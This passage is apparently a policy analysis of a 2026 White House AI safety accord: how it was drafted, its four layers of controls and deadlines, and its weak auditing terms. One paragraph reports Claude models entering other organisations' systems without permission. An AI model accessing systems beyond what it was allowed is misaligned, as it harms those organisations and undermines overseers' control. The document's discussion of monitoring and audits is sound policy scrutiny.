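Karpf also wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman had postponed OpenAI's stock market flotation to 2027. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he wanted to wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic continued preparing for its own flotation. In its leaked prospectus, it described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

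Karpf's criticism has some merit, because public shareholders may press a company to grow when it ought to wait. But postponing an IPO does not slow AI. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and that money buys as many chips as money raised from the public. So Altman's delay is weaker evidence of caution than it sounds, and Amodei's refusal to delay is weaker evidence against him. The warning in the prospectus doesn't prove sincerity either, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

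### How Zuckerberg came to draft the accord

The industry's safety statement came from Zuckerberg and Huang, who had both largely dismissed fears of catastrophe. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. They sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the White House lunch. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped to win support for it. Two people who spoke to Politico said that Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the text.

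Trump and the company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the name Trump now wants the government to use for AI. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk signed for their companies, Sundar Pichai for Google, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Altman gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

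The accord calls for each company to have four layers of controls, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on them in December.

| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
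| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

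The mention of hacking was a response to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had also reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). This was an odd goal for an administration that opposed the antitrust waiver, because competitors would need the waiver to restrain one another's releases. The accord mostly avoids the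 problem by making every company responsible for its own technology and setting no limit on how fast any of them may develop it.

The accord therefore leaves out the main thing Amodei had asked for. It provides for outside checks, though without the employee-like access that Anthropic had promised, and some joint work on standards. It does not slow anybody down or call for an agreement with foreign governments. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start", while Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

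### The exchange at the lunch

Just after the executives agreed to sign, Huang and other technology leaders questioned Amodei about his public warnings, people familiar with the lunch told The Wall Street Journal. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. Stan relayed the Journal's account but could not verify it. The group then went outside and gathered around Trump to present the industry as united.

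Huang and Amodei continued their quarrel over lunch, which they had no need to do if they were staging it for the public. This is evidence that their disagreement is real. Their appearance together for the cameras that day is more likely to have been a performance than the quarrel was.

It is not very strong evidence, though. The lunch was private only in that reporters were absent. Trump was the host, and Huang may have wanted him to see Amodei under pressure from the rest of the industry. Someone soon talked to a newspaper about the lunch, and anyone at the table could have guessed that would happen.

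The report also leaves open what the others objected to. They asked about his public warnings, and his answer about honesty suggests that they wanted to know why he kept making them. They might have asked because they thought the warnings were false, or because they thought them partly true but bad for business. The exchange makes a staged quarrel less likely, but it doesn't show whether the quarrel came from different beliefs or conflicting interests.

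### What the signatories have done since

For two months the companies had promised audits without saying when the audits would begin or who could carry them out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define independence, set qualifications for auditors or deal with conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the accord.

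On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met the six signatories and agreed on the deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force who had doubted the companies' sincerity in September, attended. The companies made a weaker promise about their boards than about the auditors. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January.

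The order of the deadlines is also a problem. Each company must hire an auditor a month before its minimum standards for controls are due, so at first the auditor may have little to measure the company against. The company might ask the auditor to help write the standards. Desai warns against this, because a firm that helps design controls is a poor judge of whether they work.

### Whether the accord cost anyone anything

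The signatories had already accepted most of the accord's terms. Huang had backed outside auditors, Zuckerberg had given Meta's independent directors a role in safety, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published safety frameworks. They could all sign without giving up positions they had defended in public, since the accord did not require Huang to accept a new law or Amodei to withdraw a warning.

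The accord is therefore mainly an agreement on terms that demand little of its signatories. It shows that these men can meet and sign a common text despite their public hostility. But it is weak evidence of whether they could agree to more demanding terms, because they left out the harder question of speed. Altman's and Musk's support for Amodei is better evidence that hostile competitors can find common ground on a hard issue, although they have not yet agreed on any limit.

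The terms carry some risk for the companies. Outsiders can now see which companies miss their dates. An auditor's report may contain bad news, and a lawyer could later ask a court to make the company hand it over. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceiving customers. It has done so when companies broke published promises about privacy, and it might treat a broken safety promise the same way. Ferguson, who leads the commission and attended the meeting that set the dates, would be well placed to bring such a case, but an administration that praised the industry's "self-policing" may not be eager to punish it.

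Signing the accord may also have hurt Amodei politically, because it gave opponents of regulation a reason to say that the companies were already dealing with the problem. Sacks used the accord in roughly this way. Refusing might have hurt Amodei more, since the industry's loudest advocate of safety would have been the only participating frontier developer to reject a safety pledge.

How companies respond to their auditors' findings will be a better test of their restraint than their signatures. A company gives up little by hiring an auditor in December, but it would give up a good deal if the auditor found a serious fault in a model ready for sale and the company held the model back while a competitor released its own. The accord does not require a company to do that, so a signatory that did would show more restraint than it had promised.
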